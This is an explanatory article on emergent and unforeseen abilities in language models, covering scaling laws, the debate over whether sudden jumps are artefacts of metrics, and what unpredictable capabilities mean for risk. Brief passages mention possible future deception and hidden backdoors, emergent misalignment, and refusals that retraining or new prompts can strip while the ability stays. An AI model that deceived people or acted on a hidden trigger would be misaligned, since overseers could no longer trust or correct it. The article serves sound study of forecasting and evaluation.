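# Emergent and Unforeseen Capabilities in Language Models: What They Are and How Developers Guard Against Them

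## What is an emergent or unforeseen capability?

In research on language models, an emergent capability is usually one that a large model has and smaller models of the same kind lack. An unforeseen capability is one that the model's developer did not predict. A capability is often both, and writers regularly say "emergent" when they mean "unforeseen". But a capability can be one without being the other, and the distinction matters to anyone worried about dangerous abilities.

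### How a language model comes by its abilities

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer has the network predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the model's abilities into it, so a programmer can't trace them rule by rule as in an ordinary program. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Havlík calls this "creation without understanding". He admits that the phrase exaggerates a little, since engineers know exactly what arithmetic each artificial neuron performs. But they cannot work out from that arithmetic which skills the whole network will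 have.

Training a language model to predict text can also teach it skills that improve its predictions. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives the example of a story. It is easier to guess what a character will say next if you know what the character wants and can separate what has happened from what the character has noticed. Training rewards this reasoning only indirectly, because it leads to better guesses. Nolfi adds that the less closely a skill is tied to prediction, the less likely training is to produce it, which is why the more complex abilities still surprise him.

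Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. Developers fine-tune the network on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific report of that name, gains in ability were increasingly coming from this stage by February 2026. An explainer from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Developers find out what the trained model can do by testing it, largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

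Developers can predict a model's pretraining loss well. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A scaling law is the curve that researchers fit to the fall in loss as models grow. If L is the loss and C is the training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, the law has roughly the form L = aC⁻ᵇ, where researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller training runs. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and every doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2⁻ᵇ. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of training data. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares compute, parameters and data to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because a shortage of any one limits the result. The loss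 cannot keep falling this way forever, because part of any text is impossible to predict, but the trend has held over several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate how well a larger model will predict text before spending the money to train it, but this estimate does not cover what else the model will be able to do.

### From "More Is Different" to a definition

The idea of emergence came to this field from physics, largely through Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, although the essay never uses the word "emergence". Anderson, a physicist, criticized the view that, because everything obeys the same fundamental laws, only the people who study those laws do fundamental work. He argued that being able to reduce a thing to simple laws does not mean we can start from those laws and rebuild it.

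His worked example is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with nitrogen at the tip. The nitrogen passes through the base by quantum tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed the much heavier phosphorus trifluoride inverting at any measurable rate, and for a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms it no longer makes sense to expect inversion. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the larger ones behave differently. The change is gradual in this series, though it is a sharp phase transition in the essay's other cases, such as superconductors.

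*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the term "emergent" to G. H. Lewes in 1877 and its use for neural networks to John Hopfield in 1982. *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, a retrospective with contributions from eight scientists, credits Anderson with crystallizing the idea.

Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, applied the idea of emergence to large AI models. He was responding to a long report by Bommasani and colleagues, who had called a system's behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". He objected that this describes self-organization, and used "emergence" in an older sense, in which changing a quantity at some point changes the behaviour in kind. He expanded on this in January 2022 in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, where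 he reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes, such as the chain reaction in a large enough mass of uranium, and let emergence include gradual ones, such as the specialization of work as populations grow. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he summed up emergent behaviour as new capabilities "not explicitly designed or intended", which is close to the definition he had set aside a few months before.

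Researchers now most often cite a narrower definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

Wei and colleagues' evidence is a set of graphs in which each point is one model, with training compute on the horizontal axis and the score on a test on the vertical axis. Most of the tests use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples and a new problem into the model's input, without training the model further. Wei and colleagues call the pattern emergent when the score stays near random guessing over a wide range of compute and then climbs well above it.

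Three-digit arithmetic is the best-known case. Versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then clearly higher at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise at about 10²³ FLOP. Ganguli and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters got under 1% correct, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The "emergent" scale therefore marks the point where scores first rise clearly above zero. Passable accuracy came only with the model thirteen times larger, and the GPT-3 family had no model between those two sizes.

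The Word in Context benchmark shows that even a model's developers can have trouble predicting what more scale will do. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance when given one example, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³. GPT-3's developers reasonably suspected that a model that only predicts the next word was poorly suited to the task, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then built PaLM, which also predicts the next word, and it scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The jump came between PaLM's 62-billion- and 540-billion-parameter versions, so more scale was enough without a change of design.

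These thresholds are not fixed. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models that were larger and trained with more compute stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues name better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Since 2023, researchers have also disputed whether the jumps come from the models or from how testers score them.

### Not designed, sudden, unforeseen

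Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, count at least four uses of "emergent" in the research literature. Two of these are opposites, since one means an ability the model was not trained for and the other means an ability it learned from its training text. Discussions of danger focus mostly on three ideas: that nobody designed the ability into the model, that it appeared suddenly as models got larger, and that nobody predicted it.

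An ability that nobody designed is not always sudden or surprising. With only examples in the prompt, GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, beating systems that researchers had fine-tuned for such tasks. But its score had risen smoothly and predictably with model size, so Wei and colleagues do not call the ability emergent.

A capability can appear suddenly even when researchers are training for it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions on a kind of scratchpad. The scratchpad helped only models with at least about 40 million parameters. A sudden change can also be predictable. Ice, Steinhardt's example of a phase transition, melts abruptly at a known temperature.

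An ability can be unforeseen even when it grows without a jump. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and tested how well the models predicted who would reoffend. Accuracy rose with size to 63% in the largest model, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the descriptions included race, the largest model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92. Nobody had built these models to judge defendants. The researchers chose the task to show how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed, and they think nobody should use the models for it.

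The speed of progress can surprise researchers even on abilities they are already tracking. CSET recounts that in 2021, in forecasting contests Steinhardt organized, researchers predicted how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later. Their predictions were far too low.

Of the three ideas, failure to foresee a capability matters most for safety. Almost everything a language model does is undesigned, including its correct grammar, so that label doesn't distinguish one capability from another. A developer who has forecast a sudden jump has time to prepare safeguards, whereas a slow rise can pass a dangerous level if nobody is measuring it. Suddenness still matters because it removes the warning developers would otherwise get from smaller models.

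Rogers and Luccioni remark that if "emergent" only means that the developers were unaware of something, then training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the Web. ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves because the Web is full of chess games. They also deny that anyone has shown an ability to arise with no basis in the training text, since no one has a method for tracing a model's output back to all the text that might have contributed to it. Both points seem right, but neither is very reassuring. Whether a capability is unforeseen does depend on the observer, but the developer has to decide whether to release the model, and an ability is no safer because the model learned it from an obscure part of the Web.

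Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) raise a different objection, from complexity science. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, they argue that a system shows emergence when a new, simpler description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic detail. Fluid dynamics does this for water, since an engineer can work with pressure and total mass and ignore the position of each molecule. On this view, an abrupt rise in a test score is irrelevant, and ordinary words such as "learning" and "compression" cover most of what people call emergent in language models. Havlík disagrees and counts the abilities of neural networks as emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics or biology. Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter test and report that nobody has yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities in the catalogue by Wei and colleagues. The dispute is about how to explain a model's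 abilities, and a developer may still need to know whether a model can find holes in a bank's software even if no simpler description of the network exists.

### From surprise to risk

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues, all at Anthropic, made the best-known argument that emergence is dangerous. It starts from the scaling laws. Because loss falls predictably with scale, a company can estimate what a larger model will cost and how much better it will be in general, which makes a very large investment much less risky. Scientific curiosity and prestige are further incentives, so larger models will be built.

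Their particular abilities, however, can appear abruptly even while loss falls smoothly. Any single task is a tiny slice of all the text a model might produce, so it can change quickly while the whole changes slowly, just as the weather on one day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Testing after training reveals only some abilities, because users can type anything, and an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to enter the input that brings it out. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, but players found ways to make it talk about any subject they liked. Companies therefore have strong reasons to build and release systems without knowing everything the systems can do. Some of the unknown abilities may be harmful, and some may be absent from every smaller model that researchers could have studied.

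The premise about incentives had good support even then, since organizations in several countries announced a burst of models of similar size about a year after GPT-3. The inference from surprising capabilities to harmful ones had weaker support. Ganguli and colleagues give arithmetic, a multiple-choice exam, and short programs as examples of abrupt change, and they call these examples "relatively anodyne." They were reasoning by analogy from these abilities to harmful ones. The analogy is fair, since models can learn both harmless and dangerous skills through next-word prediction, but it doesn't show how often harmful abilities should appear.

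Wei and colleagues likewise argue, in a short passage on "emergent risks," that if abilities can appear without being included in pretraining, so can risks. The evidence they review is mixed, and much of it shows trends rather than jumps. Larger models did better on one test of gender bias but worse on another bias test when the context was ambiguous. They also memorized more of their training data. On a test of truthfulness, larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods, though the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher did much better than chance on a multiple-choice version. Wei and colleagues maintain that such risks deserve attention whether or not they fit the paper's definition of emergence. They also list dangers that might exist only in future models, including inadvertent deception and hidden backdoors, and concede that research on emergent abilities itself encourages people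 to build bigger models.

In 2021, Steinhardt estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. He gave hacking as an example of a capability that might leave them too little time, a worry that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made concrete in 2026.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

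These arguments are mainly about capability, which is what a model can do. Propensity, what a model tends to do, has to be measured differently. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. The paper notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI also calls for attention to propensities.

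The mathematics shows the difference. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task rises with the system's ability relative to the task's difficulty, so more ability never hurts. A propensity has a band instead. Romero and colleagues place each system on a scale from −3 to +3 and give each task a lower and an upper limit; a system whose tendency falls between the limits should succeed, and one that falls outside them on either side should fail. A financial adviser can be too cautious as well as too bold. ("Emergent misalignment", despite its name, concerns propensity: it is the finding that fine-tuning a model on some narrow task can make it behave badly across many unrelated ones.)

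Tests often confuse the two. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists this among the common faults of existing evaluations, along with confusing either one with the mechanisms that make a model refuse. A model that refuses to write a computer virus gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know how. But the two models pose very different risks, because a new prompt or a little more training can remove the first model's refusal and leave its ability in place.

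## Are the jumps real, or an effect of how ability is measured?

Every curve in the catalogue of emergent abilities plots a score, which depends on the metric chosen to grade the model's answers. For three-digit addition, the usual metric gives no credit to an answer with one wrong digit. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that metrics like this can produce the reported jumps on their own. They accept that large models solve problems that small ones fail, but they argue that models improve steadily as they grow and that the metric makes this improvement look sudden.

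### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose, in line with the scaling laws, that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows, so that loss = (N/c)ᵅ, with c positive and α negative. (The argument needs a smooth fall but not this exact formula.) The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, p, that the model gives to the correct token. So p = exp(−(N/c)ᵅ), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

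Now let the answer be L tokens long, and let the tester give credit only if all of them are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of full credit is pᴸ. A tester who counts wrong tokens instead will find L(1 − p) of them on average. That count falls in step with p, while the chance of full credit stays near zero until p is high. For a ten-token answer the numbers are:

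| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but the strict score rises only from 0.1% to 11%. When p goes from 0.8 to 0.99, the model makes about two fewer mistakes, and the score rises from 11% to 90%. Someone who saw only the strict score would think an ability had suddenly appeared.

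Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5 the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. The tester then concludes that the model can't do the task at all. Gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the effect, because a gradual rise between two sizes looks like a single step on the graph.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer is a single letter. The usual metric gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model goes from wrong to right when its probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general form with a hidden score, z = a log s + b, that rises gradually with scale s. The test result is 1 when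 z is above a pass mark and 0 when it is below, so measured ability jumps even though z rises smoothly. A real benchmark averages over many questions that each cross the pass mark at their own scale, so this mechanism produces a sharp jump in the benchmark score only if many of them cross at about the same scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors on different tokens are not independent, since an early mistake in a sum can make later digits wrong. They defend assuming independence by noting that it produces curves resembling the published ones.

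### Testing the explanation

Researchers working on BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had already noticed that some jumps disappear when the metric gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had also warned that scoring by exact match can make many small improvements look like emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues derived predictions from this idea and checked them in three ways.

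They first re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic, because it was the most prominent example and because OpenAI let outsiders query the models. They asked four versions, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer, and the improvement was smooth. Because the outputs were the same under both metrics, the difference between the curves can only come from the scoring. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on strict accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ implies.

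They had no access to other companies' models, so for the second test they surveyed published BIG-Bench results. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an "emergence score", which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of them, exact string match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

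The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because those might just be the metrics that testers use most. To avoid this problem, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. The jumps disappeared. They also warn that some jumps could be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of possible curves at about a million, though these figures multiply out to closer to 90,000. Either way, a few curves would probably look abrupt by luck.

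For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they changed the metric to count only images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, and the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. They got similar results with networks that classify handwritten digits and characters when they gave credit only for classifying a whole set correctly.

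The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also mention two theories under which some jumps would be real. In one, the scaling law itself has a break. In the other, language is made up of many separate skills, and a model can do a task only once it has learned every skill the task requires.

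Stanford HAI, the AI institute at the researchers' university, went further in its public account, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent capabilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Do any jumps survive a smoother score?

Berti and colleagues think the arithmetic result is less robust than it seems. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is nearly right by edit distance, because only one token is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the logarithmic axis on the graph of results from the larger test, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%. And they point out that the paper describes its model as matching the data "qualitatively", with no error bounds or statistical test.

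The example of the sum shows that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, but Schaeffer and colleagues only need a measure that improves gradually while accuracy seems stuck. Gradual improvement shows that the smaller models were already getting closer to the right answer. The objection about the axis is stronger. A rise that looks smooth on a logarithmic axis may be predictable, but it can still be large. Much of the disagreement comes from treating "sudden" and "unpredictable" as the same property. If p rises smoothly and someone is tracking it, the jump in p¹⁰ is both sudden and predictable.

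Berti and colleagues also dispute the criterion in the BIG-Bench survey, which by their account counts a curve as emergent only if its emergence score is above 100. They would consider scores of 20 or more. To show how strict the cutoff is, they imagine four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks like a jump but has an emergence score of only 8.5. That example would also fail their own cutoff of 20. The problem is the formula, which divides by the typical step, so the score depends heavily on how flat the rest of the curve is.

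Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument and thought it incomplete. They wrote that a lack of partial credit cannot explain jumps on classification tasks, because a one-word answer is either right or wrong. They added that it also cannot explain why the intermediate steps of a long problem suddenly become better than chance. When they rescored three tasks with metrics that do give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text, the jumps remained.

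Some of these replies hold up better than others. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE also change sharply when the error rate changes a little, so a metric that gives partial credit can still produce a sudden jump. Multiple-choice grading also applies a threshold, even though it involves only one token. Wei and colleagues' measurements of loss on six BIG-Bench tasks partly support the sceptics, since the loss was already improving at sizes where the ordinary score was close to random. But on three of those tasks, the loss curve had a bend at the point where the ability appeared. On the other three, which were multiple-choice, the losses on right and wrong options fell together until a certain scale, where they separated and accuracy rose. Below that scale, the models were apparently improving at something other than telling right answers from wrong ones.

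Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this by training more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams across many subjects, and an English set of school mathematics problems and its Chinese translation.

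Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option had the same tipping point. The Brier score, where lower is better, was already falling before that point, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option exam, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Any improvement down to 0.75 may therefore only mean that the model has become less overconfident, and the models scored below 0.75 only after reaching the tipping point. Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks, though this relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores. If they are right,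 the smooth metric hid a real change.

This is good evidence that changing the metric does not remove every tipping point. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The tipping point still makes prediction harder, since someone with results only from above 2.2 would have seen a flat line and might have expected it to continue. The results on each of the four benchmarks may also have a less interesting explanation. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, so the pᴸ argument applies to them. On MMLU, there is earlier evidence that scores jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format, which is much less interesting than learning law or chemistry. The 2.2 figure is also meaningful only for these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

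A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues review, provides evidence that avoids both readings. Gu's team mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Below a certain share of biographies in the mixture, the models memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, a continuous measure that involves no exam format. The proposed explanation is that a network has limited capacity, which training allocates among the different parts of its data.

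Berti and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang (2025), who found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks in two sets of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. Scores changed gradually with model size and sometimes fell. But these leaderboards combine models that different developers trained on different data. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the average would still be smooth, so this result is weak evidence about whether a single developer will see a jump.

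### Identical training runs with different results

Nearly all of these curves rest on one model per size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the training using very small networks of the same general type as language models. They trained 200 networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

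At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters: networks that could handle the longer numbers and networks that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trains one network per size sees a result from only one cluster each time. If one network lands in the failing cluster and the network at the next size lands in the successful one, the graph shows a breakthrough. On a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues found one seed that produced a textbook jump and another that produced a nearly steady rise.

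The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous measure that still depends on getting every token right. Strict scoring therefore did not create the clusters. There was also a real threshold in depth. Single-layer networks never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs did not succeed until the networks were well above this minimum size, so a curve drawn from single runs can put the threshold in the wrong place.

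For larger models, the researchers needed a shortcut. They reset the final layers of Qwen2.5, a family of models with openly available weights, to random values and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 500-million-parameter version again split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model was not producing valid answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably learned to produce them. In a third experiment, on how English forms questions, most six-layer networks applied the correct grammatical rule every time, while a few never did.

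These results make both original positions look too simple. Each network has either learned the trick or not, and a better metric doesn't change that, but the probability of learning it can rise smoothly. However, the results come from toy tasks and from a partly erased model relearning an answer format. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see whether a dangerous skill appears in only some runs.

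The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as sudden, then says that the suddenness is contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a practical standard, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the set of questions counted, and if researchers can also find a mechanism inside the network that explains it.

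### Is it all in-context learning?

Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's measured ability. In 2023, Lu and colleagues proposed that most emergent abilities are a single ability, in-context learning, in which the model works out the task from solved examples in its input. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without giving examples in the prompt. The models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a quiz on Hindu mythology, which a model can pass from memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning models to follow instructions makes them more useful but does not give them real reasoning ability.

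If this is right, memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) account for a long list of seemingly mysterious abilities. But nobody programmed in-context learning into the models either, and it also gets stronger with scale, so its emergence still needs explaining. The account offers limited comfort about misuse, because a person who wants help with something harmful can put examples in the prompt. It is more reassuring about a model acting on its own, with nobody to supply examples.

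The experiment also tested models that are now old. Berti and colleagues doubt that its conclusions carry over to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions and outperformed human experts. That score is hard to reconcile with the idea that models given no solved examples can only remember facts and parse sentences, though it doesn't prove that o3 reasons in any deep sense.

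### What the dispute means for risk

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case, a model that used to fail at a ten-step task would still start to succeed at it over a fairly narrow range of sizes. Many kinds of harm depend on complete success. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an attack that needs ten steps in a row fails if any one of them does. If the chance of success at each step rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 35%. The average number of mistakes per attempt falls smoothly from two to one, but that makes no difference to the person harmed when an attack succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people care about, and that human judgments might also have thresholds.

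A model can contribute to harm without completing a whole task, because a partly correct plan can help someone who is able to fix the rest. An attacker can also try again. At p = 0.5, a model completes the ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks. But someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. Models that correct their own mistakes will do better than the formula suggests, because a wrong step no longer ruins the attempt.

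Developers can use a smooth curve as a warning. Critics of emergence recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or a very large test if the metric must be strict. But it is hard to know what to measure. Every addition problem has one correct answer, so a tester can check how close a model came, token by token. Finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software has no such answer key, and there may be many ways to do it. Even a tester who has measured the success rate per step must know how many steps the real task takes. At a 90% success rate per step, a model completes a five-step task 59% of the time and a twenty-step task 12% of the time.

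Even the right measurement, taken in time, can fail to warn developers. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the probability of the correct answer stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2, so smaller or less-trained models showed no trend to extrapolate. If the clusters Zhao and colleagues found also occur in large models, a developer might correctly estimate that a training run has a 30% chance of producing some ability and still have to test the finished model to find out whether it has that ability.

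## Why is it hard to know what a model will be able to do?

A developer can forecast a model's pretraining loss, but the loss barely moves while ability changes a great deal. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain why, using the scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the loss from the part of any text that nobody could predict. For a model so large that the N term hardly matters, going from 100 billion to a trillion training tokens lowers the loss by 8%, from about 1.95 to 1.79. But the avoidable part of the loss, above 1.61, falls by nearly half, from 0.34 to 0.18.

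A model's misunderstandings add to the avoidable part of its loss. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on that choice. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but the total loss doesn't show which mistakes they have stopped making.

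### A score depends on the wrong answers too

Scoring individual questions also discards information. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), the three researchers who had called emergent abilities a possible mirage worked with a larger team to trace each step in scoring a multiple-choice question. The loss on the correct answer gives that answer's probability among everything the model could write next. The tester then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model usually gets a grade of 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't.

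If a model puts 40% on the correct option out of four, that doesn't settle the score. With the other 60% spread evenly, the model is right. With 50% on one wrong option, it is wrong. Here is an invented example with three models and one question:

| Model | Correct option | Most tempting wrong option | Other two options together | Correct option's share after rescaling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
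| Small | 10% | 6% | 4% | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 10% | 38% | 0 |
| Large | 60% | 25% | 5% | 67% | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer rises steadily, but the score falls and then recovers, because the medium model has also learned to assign substantial probability to one wrong answer.

Schaeffer's team looked for this effect in five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. They measured how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, which consists of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did after that probability was rescaled to the listed options, and grading answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, did not recover the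 lost information, so a continuous metric can smooth a curve without making it predictable.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because shifts of probability between wrong options don't cancel out. Such a shift matters only when one of the wrong options is close to overtaking the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, but the amount on the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude. It is unclear whether such forecasts would work.

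This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. When a model has to write a working program, there is no list of wrong options, and much of the uncertainty comes from the number of skills the program requires.

### Skills that need each other

If a task needs three independent skills, and a model applies two of them correctly 95% of the time and the third 20% of the time, it will complete the task in 18% of attempts. Perfecting the two strong skills would raise this only to 20%, but raising the weak one to 90% would raise it to 81%. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating models on an artificial task, compares the combined ability to a logical AND because it needs all its parts. The arithmetic is the same as for an answer that must have every token right, but here partial credit reveals progress on the weak skill only if the tester knows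 which skill it is and how to test it.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how a network's loss can fall smoothly while it learns separate skills abruptly. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that a network either has learned a given piece or hasn't. In their model, networks learn the most often used pieces first. If the k-th piece is useful in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1), then the avoidable loss after n pieces is proportional to n^−α, a smooth power law, even though the network learns each piece in a single step.

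Michaud and colleagues built a test case that the theory had to explain if it worked at all. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia family of language models, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can then explain both sudden and gradual improvement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually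 underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

If the theory is roughly right, a developer can work out from a loss forecast how many pieces the next model will learn, but not which ones. Models would learn a skill late if it rarely helps them predict text, and every model tested so far might lack it.

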